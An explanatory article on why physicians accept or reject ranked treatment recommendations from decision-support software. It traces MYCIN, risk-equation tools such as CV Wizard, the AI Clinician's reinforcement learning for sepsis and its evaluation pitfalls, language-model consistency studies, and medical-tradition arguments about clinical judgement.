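# Why physicians accept or reject ranked treatment recommendations from decision-support systems

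## Ranked treatment recommendations and the first attempts to use them

A clinical decision support (CDS) system is software that combines a patient's data with medical knowledge or a statistical model to inform a clinician's decision. Hospitals and clinics use these systems to catch dangerous prescriptions, estimate risks, remind staff of overdue tests and advise on treatment. Some that advise on treatment produce a ranked treatment recommendation, which orders a patient's treatment options from most to least preferred or names only the top one. Such programs have existed since the 1970s, but physicians have often left them unused or rejected their advice, even when the programs had matched specialists in tests.

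### Four kinds of output

CDS output takes four main forms, and each leaves the physician a different amount to decide.

An alert interrupts one particular action. In *Computer, MD*, a journalistic study of hospital software in Boston, Feblowitz (2010) watched a researcher order nitroglycerin for a fictitious patient who was already taking sildenafil (Viagra), a combination that can lower blood pressure to a fatal level. An orange warning filled the screen, and the researcher could stop the sildenafil, cancel the nitroglycerin, or prescribe both and give a reason. The warning addressed only that mistake, and the physician would still have to decide what the patient should take instead.

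A risk score, such as an 18% chance of a heart attack within ten years, describes the patient's danger but doesn't recommend a treatment. An unordered set of options might list four blood-pressure drugs that a guideline permits, with no preference among them. A ranked list orders those four drugs from most to least recommended. The ranking matters for acceptance because a physician who prescribes the third drug on the list has visibly departed from the advice, while one who prescribes any drug from an unordered set has followed it.

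Ranking treatments for one patient also differs from ranking patients for one scarce treatment, as a transplant service does with people waiting for a liver. With a ranked treatment recommendation, the dispute is about what would help one patient most, rather than which patient should be treated first.

### Why treatment is harder to advise on than diagnosis

A diagnosis can often be checked. If a new blood test points to liver disease, a pathologist can examine a piece of the liver to confirm it or rule it out. Physicians can seldom check a choice of treatment this way. A patient who takes drug A and recovers might have recovered sooner on drug B, or without any drug, and nobody can observe those other outcomes. A randomised trial can show which drug works better on average, but not what the other drug would have done for a particular patient.

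The Stanford researchers who built MYCIN, an early program for choosing antibiotics, needed a standard for grading its advice. In *The Problem of Evaluation* they considered two and rejected both. The first was the organism that the laboratory eventually grew from the patient's samples. But if the program recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the cause turns out to be a fifth, so rare that no expert had expected it, the advice was still reasonable when the program gave it. The second was the patient's outcome, but some patients die of overwhelming infection under the best available care, and others improve on the wrong antibiotic. The researchers therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with experts, even where the experts later proved mistaken.

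Testing a program by its agreement with experts can show that it is as good as the experts think they are, but it cannot easily show that patients would do better if physicians followed the program, which is what a sceptical physician would most want to know.

### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

MYCIN grew out of discussions between medical and computer science researchers that began at Stanford in 1972. It dealt first with bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and later with meningitis. With both infections, a physician often has to prescribe before the laboratory identifies the organism. MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules, which the team wrote with infectious disease specialists, and about 1,000 further facts in tables.

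The program began by scoring the organisms that might be responsible. Each rule linked findings to a conclusion and carried a weight, the certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). In a simplified example, if the culture came from blood, the organism is a rod that does not take up the Gram stain, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. When two rules supported the same organism with weights x and y, the program combined them as x + y − xy, so weights of 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9. Further supporting evidence raised the score but never past 1, and evidence against the organism lowered it. The team first tried to treat the weights as ordinary probabilities but later rejected that interpretation, as they explained in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. When two members of the team varied the weights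 over a wide range, MYCIN's decisions hardly changed.

Drug selection came next, and here the program had two aims that pulled against each other. The best drug for each of four suspected organisms might mean four drugs, while a patient should usually have no more than two, because of side effects, interactions and cost. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, set out the solution, which had three steps:

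1. For each organism separately, rules sorted the suitable drugs into first, second and third choices. If the organism appeared resistant to a drug, for example, that drug dropped to third choice.
2. The program then proposed combinations in a fixed order. It tried one first-choice drug alone, then two first-choice drugs, then a first with a second choice, then a first with a third, and so on.
3. It tested each proposal. The drugs had to cover all of the most likely organisms, no two could belong to the same class, and the patient's allergies, age or pregnancy must not rule any of them out. The first proposal to pass became the recommendation.

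A physician who disliked MYCIN's recommendation could strike out a drug and have the program find the next-best regimen, or type in a different regimen for comparison. In one of Clancey's examples, MYCIN recommended chloramphenicol with gentamicin, but the physician preferred ampicillin with gentamicin. Both regimens used two drugs, but MYCIN ranked the physician's lower because it combined a first choice with a third choice rather than a second. Without chloramphenicol, the regimen had to rely on gentamicin against *Klebsiella*, one of the likely organisms, and gentamicin was only a third choice for it. The physician could also ask why a particular drug was missing and get a reason, such as doubt that the organism was sensitive to it.

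Clancey and his colleagues had deliberately avoided mathematical scoring formulas because they wanted criteria that physicians could supply and would recognise. As a result, a physician could learn that one regimen stood above another in a fixed order, but not how many more patients would survive on it.

### The blinded evaluation

In the first two evaluations of MYCIN, both on bacteraemia, specialists approved of about 75% of its advice, short of the 90% the team had hoped for. The team suspected the judges of bias because they knew they were grading a computer. One judge had objected that the machine had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

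The third evaluation appeared in 1979. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on the management of meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program had taken part. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

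| Prescriber | "Equivalent" or "acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of eight judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
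| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. It led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. The statistical test showed differences somewhere among those compared (p < 0.01), but some would be expected in a group that ranged from specialists to a student. Yu and colleagues fairly concluded that the program compared favourably with Stanford's specialists. The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single case of tuberculous meningitis produced five of the seven misses.

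In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and the judges who rejected it had generally wanted two drugs. In one of the three, four judges had chosen penicillin alone themselves, and the other four marked the same prescription as unacceptable. The physicians at the county hospital, by contrast, gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. They missed nothing, but they exposed patients to more side effects. How far to guard against an unlikely organism when doing so adds toxicity is partly a matter of values, and experts differ on it.

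A later analysis of the same data found that two judges picked at random would disagree about 4 times in 10 on whether a given prescription was acceptable. When the analyst used the judges to grade one another's choices, they averaged only about 70%. MYCIN's 65% looks strong by comparison, and nobody could have reached the 90% that the team had once demanded.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

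The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but stopped before doing so, expecting physicians to reject it. By late 1978 it was used only for demonstrations and student projects. As a result, no ward physician ever rejected its advice in routine care.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with their choices and felt no need of help. Using MYCIN also took extra work. A physician had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the instructions shown at the start of a session, which explain how to end each answer and delete a mistyped word. With pauses on a busy shared machine, one consultation could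 have lasted thirty minutes to an hour.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's closing review, adds that a consultation usually ran to 50 or 60 questions and that physicians would rather telephone a specialist. It also mentions professional pride, since the program acted as the expert and the physician had to ask a machine for help, an arrangement the team found hard to get accepted in medicine. Other obstacles had little to do with physicians. Two medical collaborators were leaving, no agency would fund the medical and computing research together, and the researchers had grown more interested in new designs. New antibiotics then made the stored knowledge obsolete within five years.

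Later writers sometimes explain the program's non-use more briefly. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a workshop report, attributes it to legal concerns and half an hour of data entry. The builders' own account supports the point about data entry, but law is less prominent there and appears mainly as a reason why a physician must be able to understand a recommendation before acting on it. The builders had more direct knowledge of the decision, so their emphasis deserves more trust.

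Their next program, ONCOCIN, partly tested their diagnosis. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and from May 1981 it ran in limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic. After examining the patient, the physician entered data on a screen that imitated the clinic's paper form, which took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in the form by hand. The program then displayed a treatment, which the physician could accept or modify. Physicians used ONCOCIN, but it differed from MYCIN in more than convenience. Oncologists had helped to design it, and its advice came largely from written protocols that the clinic had already adopted, so a physician who followed it gave up less independence than one who took MYCIN's advice on antibiotics.

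The builders concluded that "acceptability is different from high performance", and admitted that they had been naive to expect a proven need and a proven program to be enough. The question of why good test results do not lead to use came up again with later systems. Inconvenience is one reason, and it was plainly enough to explain MYCIN's case. But that case does not show whether physicians would have followed the program's advice if it had been quick and easy to get.

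### From electronic records to language models

Once hospitals stored diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in electronic patient records, software could read them without a separate consultation, which removed much of the typing. People still wrote the rules that produced the advice. At the Boston hospitals that Feblowitz visited, experts debated each rule before staff entered it manually. The resulting system could check doses and allergies and recommend an antibiotic. Such systems spread slowly at first. In 2010, only about a fifth of American group practices used electronic records. Much of the systems' advice followed published guidelines, which describe what suits most patients with a condition.

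Machine learning allowed programs to rank treatments using patterns in the records of past patients. *Decision Support Systems in Oncology* describes how such programs can predict a new patient's survival, quality of life and side effects under each of several treatments. Sorting the treatments by predicted result gives a ranked list with numbers attached, which MYCIN's lacked. It is still hard to check whether a ranking is correct, because the records show how each past patient fared on the treatment received but not how they would have fared on the alternatives. Companies also began to sell treatment advice. IBM adapted Watson, the system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to cancer care, and several academic medical centres adopted it.

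The most recent systems are language models, which learn from very large collections of text and reply in ordinary prose. A physician can describe a patient in a paragraph and get back a treatment plan, with alternatives in order of preference, for almost any condition, without anyone having to write rules for each disease. But the physician cannot inspect a fixed procedure, as Clancey's readers could, and the reasons a model gives for its ranking may not be what produced it.

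### Use, acceptance, override and concordance

Studies of all these systems report several measures of success, and a system can score high on one and low on another. Four terms distinguish these measures. Use is the share of eligible visits at which someone opened, viewed or printed a system's output. Acceptance means acting on all or part of a recommendation after seeing it. Override means seeing a recommendation or alert and deciding against it. Concordance is the share of decisions in which physician and system choose the same treatment, whether or not one influenced the other.

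Suppose that a clinic has 200 visits for which its software can rank treatments.

- Physicians open the list at 120 of them, so use is 60%.
- At 66 of those 120 visits the physician prescribes the top treatment, and at 12 more adopts part of the advice, for instance the drug but not the dose. Acceptance is 78 out of 120, or 65%.
- At the other 42 visits the physician reads the list and prescribes something else. The override rate is 35%.
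- At the 80 visits where nobody opened the list, the physician happens to prescribe the top treatment 50 times. Adding these to the 66 gives 116 matching decisions out of 200, a concordance of 58%.

Those 50 prescriptions count towards concordance although the software played no part in them. It may also have had no influence on some of the 66, if the physician had chosen the drug before looking at the recommendations. A system that nobody consults could still have a concordance of 90%. The 1979 evaluation of MYCIN measured something close to concordance, along with experts' tolerance for choices unlike their own, but MYCIN was not used in routine care.

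*Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* recommends that researchers first test the quality of the advice, then whether clinicians take up the system or work around it, then whether it ever changes a decision, and only after that whether patients benefit. A system that changes no decisions cannot help anyone through its advice, however good the advice is. *MDEF-AI*, a more recent evaluation framework, likewise separates the performance of the software from the behaviour of the clinicians who use it, and its measures include their tendency to follow the software when it is wrong. The value of high acceptance therefore depends on how good the recommendations were, and on whether the physicians who overrode them had seen something that the system had missed.

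## How a system puts treatments in order

How far a physician should trust a ranked list depends partly on how the software ranked the treatments. MYCIN used rules that specialists had written. Some later systems calculate how much each treatment would lower a patient's risk. Others learn from past patients' records which doses tended to be followed by survival, and language models write an ordered plan as text. Each method has its own weaknesses, and a physician who knows them can better tell a sound recommendation from a poor one.

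### Risk equations

CV Wizard is a program for primary care that ranks ways of preventing heart attacks and strokes. HealthPartners, a medical group in Minnesota, introduced the first version in 2006, and its successor, Priorities Wizard, covers more than 20 clinical areas. The software enters data from a patient's electronic record, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, into an equation from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association that estimates the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years (Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues, 2019, *Priorities Wizard*).

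That is only a risk score. To turn it into a ranking, the software runs the equation on the patient as he is, then again with one risk factor changed to the level that treatment should achieve. The difference is the estimated benefit of treating that factor:

benefit of treating factor i = R(patient now) − R(patient with factor i at target)

Here R is the ten-year risk. The software repeats the calculation for each factor and sorts the factors by benefit. The second run can also use the blood pressure a physician would expect after adding one more drug, which gives the benefit of that drug alone. If the software sets every treatable factor to its target at once, the difference is the patient's reversible risk. In *Effect of Clinical Decision Support at Community Health Centers*, a report on a later trial of CV Wizard, reversible risk determines which patients the software flags.

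Sperl-Hillen and colleagues published an example in which a fictitious man has a ten-year risk of 18.5%. Quitting smoking would lower it by 10 percentage points, to 8.5%, so smoking is first on his list. The software suggests counselling and medication for cravings if he is ready to quit. In the table below, only the starting risk of 18.5% and the 10-point reduction from quitting smoking come from the published example. The other figures are invented for illustration.

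| Change | Points off 10-year risk of heart attack or stroke (now 18.5%) | Points off 10-year risk of stroke alone (now 6%) | Points off 2-year risk of heart attack or stroke (now 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure to target | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Cholesterol to target | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The benefits in the first column add up to 18 points, which would leave the man with a risk of 0.5%. That is far too low, because the three changes partly prevent the same heart attacks and strokes. If each change removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, which is roughly how such equations behave, quitting smoking takes him from 18.5% to 8.5%. Controlling his blood pressure then removes about 24% of what remains, or 2.1 points instead of 4.5, and controlling his cholesterol removes another 1.2. He ends at 5.2%, so his reversible risk is 13.3 points. A physician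 who took 4.5 points as the benefit of a blood-pressure drug after the man had quit would overestimate it more than twofold.

The order also depends on the outcome and time period chosen. Quitting smoking ranks first in the first column, but lowering blood pressure ranks first if the aim is to prevent strokes or to reduce risk over the next two years. Blood-pressure drugs work within weeks, whereas a former smoker's risk falls over years. The ten-year equation does not show this difference, and Sperl-Hillen and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts benefits sooner than patients get them.

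Sperl-Hillen and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate for one patient comes from the experience of large groups. The equation compares smokers with non-smokers, who differ in more than smoking, so changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the second run gives a prediction of what quitting would do, not a measurement. Randomised trials give firmer support for the effects of blood-pressure drugs and statins. They nonetheless call the method demonstrably better than the intuitive estimates of most patients and clinicians, though they cite no comparison for that claim. A clearer advantage is that the equation is public, so anyone can check the result. A physician who doubts the order can see which blood pressure or smoking status the software used and correct it if the record is out of date.

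### Reinforcement learning

Two runs of an equation aren't enough when physicians must adjust a treatment every few hours, as they do for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care staff treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right amount of each is uncertain, and each dose changes what the patient will need next.

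Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results arrive later. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied it to the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Their program, the AI Clinician, has four main elements:

- A state summarises the patient's condition. The developers collected 48 variables for every four hours of a patient's stay, and a clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients. Death and discharge are two further states, and a stay ends when the patient reaches either.
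- An action is a pair of doses. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, each including none, which makes 25 pairs.
- The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. In the Boston data, survival meant being alive 90 days after admission. Nothing that happens earlier in the stay earns a reward.
- The value of an action is the average reward that should follow from it, given how physicians or the program will treat the patient afterwards.

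The developers counted how often patients in each state who received a particular pair of doses moved to each other state four hours later. These counts give the probabilities T in the formula for the value of action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. R is any reward on reaching that state, and V is the value of being there. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In an invented example, dose pair A gives a patient a 70% chance of moving to a state worth 80 and a 30% chance of moving to one worth 20. Pair A's value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or 61.4. Pair B gives an even chance of each state, so its value is 49.5 and it ranks below A.

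But the 80 and the 20 depend on which doses the patient will get later. A procedure called policy iteration deals with this circularity. A policy is a set of rules that assigns an action to every state.

1. The program starts with a random policy.
2. It calculates the value of every state on the assumption that all patients receive the doses in that policy.
3. In each state, it switches to the action with the highest value.
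4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no switch improves the result.

Sorting the 25 values for a patient's state would give a full ranked list, but the AI Clinician recommends only the top pair. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians had given. In a second set of records, from 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the AI Clinician's recommendations, they would have been on them 30% of the time.

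### Testing a treatment policy on past records

Those patients had already been treated, mostly with other doses. To estimate how they would have fared on the recommended ones, Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose physicians happened to choose what the program would have recommended. For each four-hour step, the method multiplies a patient's weight by this ratio:

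probability of the dose under the program's policy ÷ probability of the dose under the physicians' policy

For this test, the developers gave the recommended pair a probability of 99% and the other 24 pairs a combined 1%. If that 1% is split evenly, and physicians were as likely to choose the recommended pair as one of the others, a patient who received the recommended pair counts about 2,400 times as much at that step as a patient who received the other. After several steps, a few patients can dominate the estimate.

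In the second set of records, the method valued the physicians' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100. The size of that gap is a reason for caution. If later rewards counted in full, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died. With later rewards discounted over a typical stay of 13 steps, it would mean about 2%. The actual hospital death rate was 16.4%, and the developers noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed.

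*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how such estimates can mislead. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar sepsis models on the same Boston database and found several problems.

One problem was confounding. Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so treatment can look harmful unless the records capture how sick each patient was. A physician may also act on something that nobody recorded. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that clinicians with better information than the program may achieve better outcomes even when the estimated value of their choices is lower. The estimate treats differences in physicians' choices for patients in the same state as random, though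 the physicians may have had good reasons for them.

Rarely tried treatments caused another problem. A treatment that few patients have received can get a high estimated value by chance, and a program that picks the highest value will tend to pick these overestimated treatments. Nearly all the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because there were almost no records of such patients going untreated, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for them, which makes little clinical sense.

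The test was also fragile. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment the learned policy recommended at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. One version of the test rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, because the only matching records came from patients well enough to need neither.

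As a second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. The sickest patients get high doses, so a policy can appear to save lives because its recommendations are usually far below those doses. The pattern therefore adds little support for the AI Clinician.

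The division of patients into states also affected the advice. When the group sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. A physician could receive different advice for the same patient because of a technical choice with no medical meaning.

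The AI Clinician's developers answered a later group of critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that they had excluded rarely used actions. In 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended pair more than 5% of the time. They also argued that a bias towards untreated, healthier patients would have made the program recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor. These replies fairly answer the charge that the program simply favoured rare treatments or no treatment. But in the other 237 states, physicians had chosen the recommended pair at most 5% of the time, and restricting doses cannot supply facts missing from the records. The developers agreed that the program was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients.

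They also conceded that four-hour steps were coarse. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, showed that long steps can do harm by reversing the apparent order of events. If a nurse sees a patient's blood sugar jump and raises the insulin 20 minutes later, within the same four-hour step, the processed data can make the insulin look like a response to the previous step's blood sugar, and the jump look like a result of the insulin. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of the blood sugar readings and insulin changes that fell within the same step.

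Frost and colleagues then trained programs on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Every program trained on four-hour steps treated the patients worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. For programs trained on steps of several hours, a test on the stored data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. The experiment concerned insulin, so it doesn't measure the AI Clinician's error, but it shows that a harmful policy can pass a test on past records. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of medical reinforcement learning, of which 45 relied on past records alone and only three tested their programs prospectively in people.

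### Language models

A language model can rank surgery above chemotherapy without calculating the benefit of either. If a physician asks it to estimate the benefit of each option, it may generate those figures as text, also without calculating them.

Plans made this way can still be good. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 92 physicians planned care for patients in written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 outscored those with only conventional resources, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

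A risk equation ranks treatments the same way whenever it is given the same numbers, but a language model may not. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four models the same summaries of 107 patients with cancers of the pancreas, bile ducts or nearby organs. In four separate sessions, each model chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. On average, later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, the most stable model, and 30.2% for GPT-4o, the least stable. Which model agreed most often with the hospital's specialists also depended on whether the researchers counted each model's first answer or its most frequent one.

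Other cancer studies have found anything from frequent changes to none:

- *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* reports fully consistent advice in only 37.2% of gynaecological cases when researchers repeated the question on the same day.
- In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, all three runs agreed in 61 of 90 combinations of a case and a set of guidelines.
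- In *The imitation game*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation 21 times out of 21 for each of five sarcoma cases, while the median agreement for two other models was 47.6%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a detailed plan can vary in more ways than a choice among five categories. Most of the models tested are also no longer the latest. Still, a physician who asks once can't tell from the answer whether the model would give it again.

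A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions outside medicine, found that one system gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts on more than a third of the questions. Its answers were highly repeatable while the options stayed in the same order, but could change when the researchers rearranged them. A physician who types "surgery or chemotherapy?" might therefore get a different answer from one who types "chemotherapy or surgery?".

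*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of how models rank cases by urgency, notes that the length of the list and the framing of the question can alter a ranking. One remedy is to have the model compare two options at a time and then build the full order from its answers. If it ranks drug A above B, B above C, and C above A, no order fits all three answers, and the physician has reason to doubt the ranking. Answers without such a conflict are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

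*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) compared the treatments that models recommend with how they rate the same options. The researchers described 19 mental health cases to 41 models and asked for advice, then had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). Models generally recommended treatments they rated well, but depending on the model, 3% to 14% of recommendations were treatments it rated below zero.

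Much of this apparent self-contradiction arises because the ratings concerned a first treatment, whereas many of the recommendations were for later use. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned either of two antipsychotics presented them as additions for patients who had improved too little on another drug. A physician who read only the drug names, without the conditions attached, could mistake a sensible sequence for a list of equal alternatives.

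The advice also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model included the drug in 92% of answers if the prompt was written as if by a clinician, but in only 18% if it was written as if by the patient. A model may have good reason to speak differently to a patient, but patient and clinician could then arrive at an appointment with different lists of treatments for the same illness.

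Researchers can also compare a model's priorities with a separately calculated benefit. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the preventive services that models and physicians would put first. Under the instructions that made the models most selective, their typical choices scored slightly higher than the physicians' for long visits but slightly lower for short visits, where deciding what to leave out matters most.

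### The value choices inside a ranking

Someone must decide which outcomes count and how much before a system can rank treatments, even if it predicts the effects of each one perfectly. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that developers record who chose the objective and whose outcomes it includes. For example, a program rewarded for shorter hospital stays may free beds for other patients by sending some home too soon.

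The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so a patient who goes home well and one who survives with permanent kidney failure both score +100. The developers had good reason to avoid short-term targets, because trials had shown that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival. But the choice of reward affects the recommended doses. When *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* added a reward for progress during the stay, the recommendations moved closer to what clinicians had done. Zhao's view is that when small changes to the reward produce very different advice, there is a problem with the study's objective and the best treatment hasn't yet been found.

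Side effects raise the same difficulty. Suppose drug A prevents 4 heart attacks per 100 patients and causes 3 serious bleeds, while drug B prevents 3 heart attacks and causes 1 bleed. If a bleed is w times as bad as a heart attack, the net benefit is 4 − 3w for A and 3 − w for B. Drug A ranks first if w is below 0.5, and drug B if it is above. Clinical data cannot determine w, and two patients may reasonably choose different values. In MYCIN's evaluation, the judges who disagreed about giving penicillin alone faced a similar trade-off between protection and harm.

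CV Wizard's risk equation leaves out the side effects of treatment. But including them in a program's reward doesn't guarantee safety. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that effectiveness and safety don't always improve together. Zhao advises prohibiting the gravest harms outright, because a program can accept even a large penalty in exchange for other gains. Festor, Jia and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), where they defined four clinical hazards to check the AI Clinician against.

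Considering cost can also change the order of treatments. Neither CV Wizard's equation nor the AI Clinician's reward includes what a treatment costs the patient, the insurer or the hospital. Language models have no fixed rule about cost, and Flathers and colleagues cite an audit in which models recommended care that cost about three times as much as the care treating physicians chose. A physician may prefer a cheaper drug because the patient would stop taking a more expensive one.

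Comparing different kinds of benefit is harder still. Once Priorities Wizard covered cancer screening and opioid addiction as well as heart disease, it could no longer rank everything by ten-year cardiovascular risk. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues considered quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. By that measure, many cancer screening services offer a middle-aged patient very little benefit, and showing the figures might lead fewer people to accept screening. But the developers also believed that patients have a right to know the average benefits and risks, even when the benefits are small.

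They also considered ranking by the patient's readiness to act, but have mainly used potential benefit. Instead, staff give the patient a printed list and ask whether any of the actions on it are of interest. The man with the 18.5% risk may say that he doesn't want to stop smoking but would take a tablet for his blood pressure. Stopping smoking remains at the top of his list, so a physician who prescribes the tablet has passed over the first recommendation to respect his choice.

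## What medical tradition says about who chooses the treatment

A physician who gives a man a blood-pressure tablet because the man doesn't want to stop smoking is following an old tradition. Medical training teaches that a physician's first duty is to the patient in the room, that clinical judgement comes from experience, that other physicians are the right people to assess that judgement, and that patients have a say in their own treatment. Ranked recommendations bear on each of these commitments. Some of the resulting objections apply to any ranking, however good, while others apply only to rankings that physicians must obey or cannot examine.

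### The patient and the average

A randomised trial averages out differences between patients that would otherwise obscure the treatment's effect, but a physician has to treat an individual patient. Tonelli (2011), in *Integrating clinical research into clinical decision making*, argues that a drug regulator can properly ask whether a treatment works on average, whereas a clinician must ask whether it will work for the patient at hand. The clinician can draw on probabilities from trials, but these never directly establish whether the treatment will work for that patient. Feinstein and Horwitz (1997), in *Problems in the 'evidence' of 'evidence-based medicine'*, made the narrower complaint that trials give results for an average participant and neglect important subgroups, such as patients with more severe symptoms.

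The drug that ranks first overall can be the worse choice for some patients. Suppose that 9.2% of patients die on drug A and 11.1% on drug B, so drug A ranks first. But one patient in ten has kidney disease, and among those patients 20% die on drug A and only 12% on drug B. A physician who follows the ranking would give a patient with kidney disease the drug more likely to result in death.

Software that took kidney function into account would put drug B first for that patient. Its estimate would still be an average, but from a smaller and more similar group. Physicians' experience has the same limitation, because by Tonelli's own account an experienced clinician compares a new patient with earlier ones. The argument therefore gives a physician good reason to ask how this patient differs from the patients whose data produced the ranking, and to override the list if the difference matters,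 but no reason to ignore the list altogether.

Tonelli also describes an ethical gap. Facts such as survival rates do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, so a recommendation also needs a value judgement from the patient, the profession or society. This objection applies to every ranking, but it is much weaker if the physician can see and change how the program weighs different outcomes. If a patient fears a bleed more than a heart attack, the physician could enter that preference and have the program rank the drugs again. The patient's values would then help determine the order, as they would in an ordinary conversation about treatment.

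### Judgement that is hard to write down

Tonelli names five considerations that bear on a clinical decision: research results, clinical experience, reasoning from how the body and the disease work, the patient's values, and features of the health system such as its resources and laws. The first three are different kinds of medical knowledge, and he argues that none always takes precedence. A trial may outweigh a physiological argument in one case but not in another. Clinical judgement consists of this weighing. Its conclusions are provisional, and two competent physicians may reasonably disagree about the same patient.

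If Tonelli is right that this weighing follows no general rule, no fixed procedure can replace the physician, because the procedure would need such a rule. MYCIN's success in its blinded evaluation is some evidence against a strong version of this claim, because written rules produced its prescriptions. Systems built with machine learning don't require experts to write the rules.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. A physician may notice that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest, or learn that nobody at home can help with injections. Software that relies on the electronic record cannot use this information if nobody has entered it. The physician then has a reason to override a particular recommendation, however well the software calculates.

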